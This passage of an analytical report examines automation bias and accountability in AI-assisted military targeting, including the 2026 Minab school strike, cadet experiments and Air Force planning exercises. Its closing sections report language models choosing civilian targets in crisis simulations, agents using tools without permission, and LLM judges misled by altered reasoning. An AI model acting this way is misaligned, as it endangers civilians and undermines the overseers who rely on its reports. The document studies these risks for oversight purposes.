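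The two sides partly describe different things. A directive can require an independent examination while a unit under pressure spends 20 seconds on it. The 20 seconds may also have been one step in a longer process that the officer did not see. Israel has not published a record of what each analyst opened and for how long, which would largely settle the question. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) notes that people without privileged access can hardly identify what such a system contributed to a particular use of force. It treats the reported cases as signs of a trend, and the evidence supports little more than that. The April 2024 accounts describe a general practice and do not trace an identified person's case from a wrong score to a strike, so they provide no specific case for examining who answered for the error.

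### Errors of trusting and of distrusting machines

| Incident | System's output | What people did | Where the error entered | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft, with no military code matched to it | Believed colleagues who reported a descending F-14 | Orientation | Nobody punished; letter of censure withdrawn |
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | Trusted the label | Sensing | Nobody |
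| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | Ordered a launch, or readied launchers that then fired automatically | Sensing, and possibly action | Nobody, though Hawley reports a recommended reprimand |
| Barisha, 2019 | A vehicle | Called in an attack | Orientation, if the men were civilians | Nobody publicly |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Suspected militants and buildings | Disputed | Orientation, if the officers are right | No individual case traced |

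The Vincennes and Patriot cases call for opposite remedies. An officer on the Vincennes needed to believe the number on the console over a shouting colleague, while the Patriot crews needed to doubt the symbol on their console. A general instruction to trust the machine less would have made the Vincennes disaster more likely, and an instruction to trust it more would not have helped the Patriot crews. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* pairs Patriot with Aegis in a case study of how an organisation's policies and procedures can produce bias.

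However, the Vincennes is only a loose example of algorithm aversion. The key officers either did not look at the altitude reading or misread it, and nobody on board rejected it as unreliable. A plain warning that the crew's report contradicted the radar might have helped more than training in when to trust computers.

Failing to fire can also be deadly. An Iraqi missile attack on USS Stark in 1987 had killed 37 American sailors, and Fogarty listed the memory of it among the influences on Rogers. During the Gulf War in 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. A timing error had built up over long hours of operation, so the system gave the crew no warning to act on. Ding notes that specialists knew of the problem and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting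 it.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval. By luck, no more came during the campaign, so the restriction led to no deaths. He argues that a supervised system becomes "a de facto fully automated system" when its crew lacks the training to intervene. He would still keep automatic modes, because people approving every shot could not cope with a mass missile attack.

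### What each kind of source can establish

Official inquiries are the best evidence of what happened and in what order, because they can compel testimony and recover data. Their value is clearest when their findings are compared with the first official statements. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts Crowe's early account of the Iranian flight with Fogarty's findings. Crowe, in effect repeating what the crew believed, had described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor. The tapes showed that it was climbing, flying more slowly and inside the corridor.

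Inquiries are less reliable at assigning blame, particularly when a force investigates itself. Ding argues that serving officers often staff these boards and avoid implicating senior procurement officials. The Vincennes report mentions Rogers more than 70 times in 153 pages and never mentions RCA. An inquiry by a second country can identify other causes. American officials attributed the misidentification of the Tornado to its transponder, whereas five of the eight factors in the British summary concern Patriot, its rules or its crew. Secrecy also limits what the public can learn. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary on the F/A-18.

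Leaks can reveal daily work that an inquiry into a single accident may miss. The six officers who described Lavender had direct experience of the work, and their accounts are harder to dismiss than one officer's would be. But readers cannot question anonymous sources, and an officer may know only one unit or one month of a war. Such accounts are good evidence that some analysts worked quickly, but they do not reliably show how many did.

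Journalists can find survivors and reopen cases that a military has closed, as NPR did with Barisha, but they often cannot see the software's output. Maven's part in that strike became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, nearly seven years after the two men died. An older report that does not mention AI is therefore weak evidence that a strike did not involve AI.

All these sources also start from cases where something seems to have gone wrong. They leave out crews who noticed a false label and held fire, and crews who ignored a correct warning without consequences, so they cannot show how often people misjudge a machine's advice. Measuring that requires experiments in which the researchers know the right answer.

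## The Minab school strike traced through the four phases

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once belonged to it. Reporters have since learned far more about how this target got onto a strike list than they did about the vehicle at Barisha.

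American responsibility for the strike is well established, although President Trump has said "I don't think it was us". Verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next to the school, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. A US official told NPR that an early military assessment also found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). The Pentagon has not published its full inquiry, so most accounts of decisions inside the US military come from unnamed officials.

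Counts of the dead range from 156 to about 180.

- Airwars identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).
- Minab's prosecutor gave a figure of 156, as Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports, though the categories he listed add up to 155. Amnesty International also gives 156.
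- Iranian state media reported 168. The Associated Press treats this as the total, whereas Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, takes it as 168 children and adds 14 adults.
- Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI* (2026).

The Airwars figure is the most reliable because it counts identified people. The explosions left many remains unrecognisable, so a count of bodies could be too high or too low.

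### Sensing

Satellite images show the building's change of use. In 2013 the school and the base still formed one compound. *When Intelligence Fails*, a March 2026 legal analysis from Just Security, reports that by 2016 a fence divided them, the watchtowers were gone and the school had three public entrances. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

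The age of the imagery, which many accounts blame for the strike, cannot fully explain it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. An image from 2019 would have been taken after the fence, the entrances and the playground were in place. If the figure is right, the military had a picture of a school, and either nobody recognised it or nobody compared it with the label.

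### Orientation

The target record still described the building as part of the base. The label came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly used it to produce strike coordinates without checking it against current intelligence. The agency's target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the entry.

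One analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the target database. The note reportedly never reached the people who planned the strike. Accounts differ on whether the analyst had recognized the building as a school. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had, while Torpey mentions only remarks about changes. A note identifying a school should have taken the building off the target list at once, but a note about new walls would only have justified a second look. Torpey credits the story to Bloomberg and The Decoder credits it to the Los Angeles Times, but both seem to be relaying the same Bloomberg reporting from June, so they should not count as two confirmations.

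The military also keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, one of the few named sources, worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. He told the Associated Press that officials knew the list was out of date and that cuts by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had stopped the centre's work on updating it.

### Decision

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about three times the daily average for the first 38 days of the war. Airwars found that the campaign's opening days covered more targets than those of any other recent American or Israeli campaign, including Gaza. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Officials told Bloomberg that the Minab site went into Maven with other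 candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day, and that work on target lists now took minutes instead of hours.

A thousand targets a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but many of them came from lists that analysts had compiled over decades, so the average is weak evidence of how long anyone spent on Minab.

The most serious allegation is that senior commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence and approved the strikes. CNN's three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated prompts to re-verify such intelligence, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts. Two of the sources told Cohen that commanders bypassed the prompts for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Nobody has reported a warning that the building was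 a school. It is also unknown who the commanders were, and whether they dismissed a warning about Minab itself or waived a whole batch of warnings.

Other checks might have caught the error. Former officers told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that human reviewers normally look over a planned target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for computer vision to compare old and new images. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but no report establishes whether vetting took place.

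Central Command's civilian-harm team had meanwhile been deliberately cut from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site before the launch. All the top commanders Hegseth polled about the civilian-harm programme in 2025 wanted to keep it intact, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026).

### Action

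Several missiles hit the compound, but accounts disagree about how many hit the school. Just Security counts three, and the Associated Press could not verify a number. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted two, a short time apart, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). According to the mission, the first hit the lower floor, and children had gone upstairs by the time the second hit the floor above.

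Nobody has reported whether anyone could have stopped the second missile. To do so, someone would have needed a live view of the school, enough time to recognise what it showed, and a way to divert or destroy a missile that may already have been in flight. If no one was watching, the duty in Article 57 to suspend an attack may never have arisen. However, Just Security treats the decision to plan several missile strikes without checking the target between them as a possible separate breach of the duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

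### The dispute over AI's part

In March, officials and former officers mostly blamed people. The New York Times (2026) reported the view that the strike reflected a common human error in wartime. Albergotti's sources argued that human analysts had put the base, a fixed target, on a list long before, whereas the military uses AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. They added that software able to compare images or search the internet might well have found the school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

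Critics accept that people created the wrong label but argue that software helped to carry it forward. Just Security suggests that a system like Maven may have "laundered" the old classification by giving it a false air of analytical confidence. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September supported this argument, saying that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale records and contradictions, though it is unclear why. If so, this was an unusual form of automation bias, in which staff took the absence of an alert as evidence that the software had checked the records, when it may not have.

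Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. The software may well have done everything the contract required, but Aegis also worked as designed aboard the Vincennes and still lacked a display its users needed.

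*Kill Chain* (Baker, 2026) criticises early coverage for asking whether Anthropic's Claude had selected the school, because the targeting ran on Maven. But Maven used Claude, so the two are hard to separate. Albergotti describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents, while The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

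The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof blames institutional choices. This explanation has the most support, since people chose to leave databases unconnected, cut the civilian-harm staff, set the pace of the first day and, if CNN's sources are right, bypass the warnings. AI is still part of this explanation, because buying software that turns hours of target work into minutes was also an institutional choice, and the software made that pace easier to reach.

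It is much less certain whether the school would have survived without Maven. A naval base near the Strait of Hormuz might have been on any first-day target list, and NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 without AI. But with fewer targets, analysts would have had more time to re-check each one.

A single strike cannot settle that question. The Minab strike shows that a wrong label can go uncorrected through years of human review and be used to aim a missile, even with people in charge at every stage. It cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because nobody outside the military knows how many of the other first-day targets were wrong or how many bad records Maven's users caught.

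### How the reported warnings change the legal analysis

Just Security's analysis appeared more than three months before CNN's report and assumed that nobody had specifically warned the commanders. The table compares the position under that assumption with the position if CNN's sources are right. The United States is not a party to the Rome Statute, so Articles 28 and 30 serve only as a standard for comparison.

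| Standard | If nobody warned the commanders | If they bypassed warnings of old data |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify (Article 57, as customary law) | Probable breach, because current imagery was available | Stronger case, because the platform had pointed out the missing check |
| War crime (Article 30) | No intent or knowledge | Still unlikely |
| Command responsibility (Article 28) | No crime by a subordinate | Same obstacle |
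| Dereliction of duty (Article 92 of the US military code) | Falls on whoever failed to update the record | May also reach senior commanders |
| State responsibility | Follows from a breach of the duty to verify | Same, with better evidence |

The warnings bear most directly on what was feasible. The United States and Israel largely created the shortage of time for checking records, since they chose when to attack and the base was a fixed target. This weakens the argument a defence lawyer could have made in March, that nobody can re-check every old record before a war. The argument still has some merit, because analysts reportedly could not update all the information before the strikes began.

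If a commander knowingly dismissed a prompt to re-verify, the likely accused in a dereliction case would be that commander rather than the person Just Security discussed, who failed to update the data and was probably fairly junior. The commander would have had the authority to wait, known that something needed checking, and lacked time mainly because of the chosen pace. A prosecutor would still have to prove a duty to act on the prompt. If the rules let commanders waive the prompt, bypassing it may have been bad judgement but not an offence. If the rules required re-verification, a deliberate bypass would look more like wilful dereliction than neglect.

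Intent remains the main obstacle to a war crimes conviction, because a commander could know that a record was old without knowing that the building was a school. A prosecutor could again argue from error rates, although no one has published the real rate. If one in 200 of the first-day records wrongly listed a civilian building as a military target, a commander who knew the rate would have expected about five such buildings among 1,000 targets.

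Just Security's test for command responsibility is whether a commander knew of a violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated one. But the Rome Statute applies the conscious-disregard test only to civilian superiors and holds military commanders to the stricter "should have known" standard. The difference matters little here, because nobody has shown that a subordinate committed a crime.

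In its September report, the UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that the failure to verify "went beyond mere negligence". In its view, US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. If CNN's sources are right, the bypassed warnings would be good evidence that US forces knew of that risk.

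The finding has two weaknesses. Recklessness probably falls short of what Article 30 requires, even though the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted it in the Galić case. The mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and "indiscriminate" is an awkward description of a precise attack on a wrongly identified building. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's reasoning, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. The White House and the State Department dismissed the report altogether, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

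### The unpublished inquiry

Within a week of the strike, the US military had completed the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible, Cohen's sources said. In a third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered that review by early July, which the sources called unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike.

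They suspected that leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassment after a similar DIA review in 2025 contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. A US official said instead that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage and that the two could not run together. One of Cohen's sources disputed this. The official's concern about independence is reasonable, since the DIA supplied the faulty label and would have been reviewing its own work. But it does not explain why Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews while its forces were still launching strikes.

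A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a report in April. On May 19 the head of Central Command said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The US official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved many layers. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul and to give details.

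*Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), a September article from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, presented the quoted phrase as a finding of the Pentagon's investigation. Torpey traces the account to a Bloomberg investigation published on September 18, which cited officials involved in the unreleased review. The phrase therefore describes what unnamed officials told reporters. Those officials were well placed to know, but they may have preferred to blame software, old databases or another command. Until the report is released, readers cannot tell which failures it treats as decisive.

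According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the report's release before November 3, the date of the midterm elections, although it had been nearly finished for months. Complexity is a weak explanation for holding back a nearly finished report until after a vote. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the law cannot give the quick clarity people want after an attack that kills civilians. That justifies waiting to assign guilt, but the Pentagon could publish the date on the target record without judging anyone.

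The Pentagon had not released the findings by November 26, as Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). A dereliction case against a senior officer would depend on who bypassed the warnings and whether the rules allowed it, and neither fact is public.

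## Whether people correct wrong advice in experiments and exercises

In an experiment, researchers know which advice is wrong and can count how many people follow it. But few experiments have tested AI advice on targeting, and most of their participants were students or members of the public. Military exercises use trained operators and harder problems, but the US Air Force's published results cover the speed and quality of the software's plans more than the operators' ability to reject bad ones.

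### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

The most direct evidence on military users comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public sample included only those respondents to a 2022 nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

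Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy by the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. They gave a first answer, saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and then kept or changed their answer. The researchers described each adviser as extensively tested or still being tested. In a control condition, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer.

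The experiment randomly varied the source of the advice, the description of the adviser and whether the advice was correct, so about half of the recommendations were wrong, even when the adviser was described as "extensively tested". The main comparison covers only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
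|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted probability of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two percentages in each column are shares of all trials, whether the AI was right or wrong. The adjusted figures cover only trials with wrong advice. If half of the cadets' 516 trials had wrong advice, their 20 errors would be 7.8% of about 258 trials, which is close to the adjusted 8.3%. The rest of the difference comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The model's 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so the gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

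The 45% figure for rejecting correct advice is much less informative. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it, which someone who had already given the right answer could not do. The number of trials suggests that the 45% includes these people. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which gives about 524 trials. The table has 516, and it should have far fewer if only disagreements had counted. Read literally, the figures would also mean that cadets rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe given that they had classified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly.

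In many of the cases that looked like algorithm aversion, the person therefore probably agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. To support their conclusion that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice, they would need to count only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed.

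The same restriction would raise the figures for automation bias, because only someone whose first answer was right can abandon it on wrong advice. If people did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, cadets gave up a right answer in about 10% of the cases where they could have, and the public in about 35%. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they suggest that the cadets' advantage is real and that their error rate is higher than 3.9%.

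### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the result, though they say they cannot prove it. Cadets knew more about AI than the public did and were more sceptical of its accuracy. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing.

The data give this explanation only modest support. If knowledge of AI protected people from bad advice, those who knew more should have made fewer errors, but the researchers' index of AI background did not predict errors once they controlled for the other factors. Skill at the task is an obvious alternative explanation. The public classified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and a person who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. Practice scores did not predict errors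 in the model either, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were all at one American institution and 72% were men, while the public sample included young people from Russia, China and Japan and was 43% male. The cadets also answered three years later, after AI chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft from three features does not depend on knowing about technology. That is a fair point about the task, but people's willingness to follow an algorithm may still have changed.

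Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and outside the laboratory it would be sensible to trust a tested system more. In this experiment, however, the description carried no information, because the "tested" advisers were wrong just as often as the others. The result therefore also shows that a few reassuring words about testing can change a future officer's judgement. In the lorry case, a commander who read "extensively tested" but never saw the tanker figure would have been worse informed than one who read nothing.

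The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert. Central Command staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale records would have made this kind of error. The advice in the experiment was also wrong far more often than a military would accept from a system in service. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 95 correct labels in a row may check the next one less carefully than a cadet checks one of ten aircraft.

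### Earlier experiments with the public and with officers

The public sample comes from a 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn of 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Only 25 of the 9,000 were in this last group, having answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

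In that larger sample, people across ages and levels of education were also more likely to switch when the adviser was described as extensively tested, except for the young, university-educated group. This general tendency makes it less likely that cadets respond to such descriptions because of something they learned at West Point.

In a 2024 experiment by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, participants had to tell enemies from civilians in a simulation and decide whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases, and they performed much worse. The advice was as unreliable as in the West Point study, but far more people followed it.

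Part of the difference comes from how reversals were counted. Holbrook's team counted them only when the robot disagreed, so its results are more comparable to the rough 10% and 35% above than to the published 3.9% and 9.0%. The tasks also differed. In the easier West Point rounds, the screen showed the evidence needed to refute the advice. Holbrook's task was deliberately uncertain, so participants had less evidence to weigh against the robot's opinion. If that explains the gap, a commander who sees the video of the lorry is in a similar position to the cadets, while one who sees only a label is closer to Holbrook's participants. Nobody has tested this by giving the same people both tasks.

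Studies of serving officers have mostly measured their trust in AI rather than whether they correct its wrong advice. Paul Lushenko's 2025 study of the US military used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge hypothetical options whose features the researcher varies. According to Kahn and colleagues, this study and a study of cadets by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow show that military respondents trust AI in principle but are conservative about how it should be used and overseen.

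Such attitudes predict behaviour poorly. The public in the aircraft study mostly believed that AI is more accurate than humans, yet they switched almost as often on the advice of a human analyst (11.1%) as on that of an algorithm (12.1%). An officer who favours strict oversight in a questionnaire might still approve a label after a few seconds when tired.

### The Air Force's planning exercises

The US Air Force has tested AI on the decision phase in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week event in Las Vegas, software developers work beside military operators on battle management tools. Much of the work concerns courses of action, which are plans for using particular aircraft, weapons and supporting forces to deal with a problem. The series began in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint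 pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

| Exercise | Human staff | AI tools | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 (April 2025) | Baseline | About seven times faster | Machine errors "on par with human error" |
| DASH 2 (2025) | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Some AI options were not viable |
| DASH 3 (September 2025) | About 19 minutes; 48% of options valid | Under a minute | 97% of options valid for the best tool |

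Accounts of the DASH 2 results differ. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the tools were as accurate as humans. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said that some of the AI plans would not have worked, and that the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. A reviewer would notice at once if a plan sent tanks on an air mission, but to notice the wrong sensor, the reviewer has to know the sensors and the forecast and check the plan against them.

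That review is harder to fit in when software produces options quickly. Suppose it produces ten options in eight seconds and an officer needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 20 minutes, longer than the human staff needed to write three plans of their own. The officer can save time by checking only the top-ranked option, but the decision then depends heavily on the software's ranking.

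DASH 3 produced the strongest figures in favour of AI. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes how seven teams, six from industry and one from the Air Force, worked with American, Canadian and British operators on problems that included planning long-range strikes and moving aircraft to other bases. If 97% of a tool's options are valid and only 48% of the staff's are, a commander who replaces the tool's plan with one from the staff will usually end up with a worse plan. The commander would then need a specific reason to override the tool, such as information the tool did not have.

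Several facts weaken the comparison. Most come from Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work and spoke to Breaking Defense for *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The Air Force both ran the exercise and scored the plans. The 97% is for the best tool, while the 48% is for the human planners as a group. The company behind that tool had cleaned every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The human planners got about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents and an hour to solve problems that the organisers had chosen from outside the planners' normal training. One planner was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

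Ohlund also said that none of the six industry tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces could carry out. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. This limitation matters because DASH 2's example of a subtle error involved weather.

The published scores compare plans written by people with plans written by software, but do not measure how many invalid AI plans the operators caught. At a validity of 97%, a set of ten options has about a one in four chance of containing at least one invalid plan, if the errors are independent. Henley reports that the operators' trust in AI rose steadily during the two weeks. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Rising trust is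 welcome if the operators also learned where the outputs tended to fall short.

DefenseScoop reported that the Air Force ran an exercise in May 2026 that combined tools from the first three events. Space Force personnel worked beside the Air Force operators for the first time, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. At the July 2026 event, a Space Force member led a joint crew. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that researchers collected data on the operators' workload and that a well-designed tool can free an operator's attention. Workload is a useful measure, but it also falls when operators stop checking.

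A tactically valid plan can also be unlawful. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which the language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose military actions for the countries involved. All three selected civilian targets. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. These general-purpose models are now old, and no human reviewed their choices, so the numbers are a poor guide to current military systems. Still, the nearly fourfold difference suggests that replacing one model with another could change how many unlawful proposals a reviewer has to catch.

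### Twenty people and two thousand

The claim that about 20 people with Maven matched an Iraq-war targeting cell of more than 2,000 also concerns output. It comes from a 2024 report by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Kahn and colleagues cite it as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but going from 2,000 people to 20 is a hundredfold cut in staff, not time.

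The comparison is between exercises and a real war fought two decades earlier. Sensors, networks and databases improved in between, so AI may explain only part of the difference. A fair test would give the same targets, some of them deliberately mislabelled, to a small cell with Maven and a larger one without it, and then count how many wrong targets each approved.

Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in May that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled the 13,000 strikes in the war with Iran and had shortened targeting timelines. This does not show what share of the targets were correctly identified in the records.

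### Agents whose evidence changes after the test

In June 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) launched Agent Network, a set of agentic systems for battle management and targeting. According to its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" and says the agents do not select or strike targets autonomously.

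Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined how much confidence such testing can justify. They drew 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They asked what each practice assumes about the system being tested and found eight assumptions that agentic systems weaken.

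Suppose a developer claims that an agent can reliably find missile launchers in a certain region, and offers the results of a thousand trials as evidence. The developer must also argue that the system and conditions in the field will resemble those in the trials. Richard and colleagues hold that this argument is the weak part of the safety claim for agentic systems. Even if the trials were run honestly and the results were excellent, the agent may still behave differently in use.

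One reason is that an agent helps to choose its own inputs. A tester can give an image classifier a fixed set of pictures, but an agent that tracks the ships in an area decides which radar, aircraft or allied report to consult next. In the field, it may therefore rely on a source that the trials didn't include. If it overlooks a source, the screen may not show the gap, because the agent also decides where the gaps are.

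Memory creates another difference, because the agent comes to act on information it did not have when it was tested. In one of the review's scenarios, an officer coming on watch inherits a mix of original observations and the agent's conclusions from earlier watches. The software version has not changed, so the usual procedure does not require a new test.

Errors can also build up over many steps. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time will get all 20 right only about 67% of the time, if the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Often they are not independent, because an early error affects later steps. Testing single answers would miss this buildup. Testing only the final recommendation might also miss errors, because an agent can reach an acceptable plan by an unsafe route, such as using a tool without permission.

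Combining agents adds problems that no test of a single agent can find. In another scenario, one agent plans supplies, a second plans strikes and a third plans intelligence collection. Each plan is sound on its own, but the three plans put the same forces in different places. Human planners used to discover such conflicts by talking to each other, and those conversations no longer happen when an agent merges the plans.

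Testers could use a language model to judge an agent's many steps, but that judge needs testing too. Richard and colleagues cite research in which altering an agent's written reasoning, while leaving its actions unchanged, raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

In the review, Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods, without testing an agent. Classified programmes may also already do more than the public documents describe. Commanders rely on human staffs even though those staffs change between training and war, which could be an objection to the review's argument. However, commanders have long experience of how human staffs fail, and can question an officer whose reasoning looks odd. There is much less experience of how a group of agents fails after three months of accumulated memory.

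According to the review, testing can still support narrow claims if the methods mature. It is more feasible to show that an agent stays within a defined role, or that software blocks it from taking certain actions without permission, than to show that it is "reliable" in general. Some evidence can come only from monitoring the agent in service, so the decision to field it has to be made again as old test results lose their value.

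### Why an operator's presence is not enough

The eighth assumption is that a human can supervise the system. Richard and colleagues argue that this requires an accurate idea of what the system is doing and is likely to do next, and the authority and time to intervene. These conditions resemble the tests of authority, information, time and competence for a fair assignment of responsibility. They do not assess ways to test the assumption, because that takes experiments on people, which fall outside the practices they collected. They leave this for later research, although it is the assumption that matters most to a commander who will answer for a strike.

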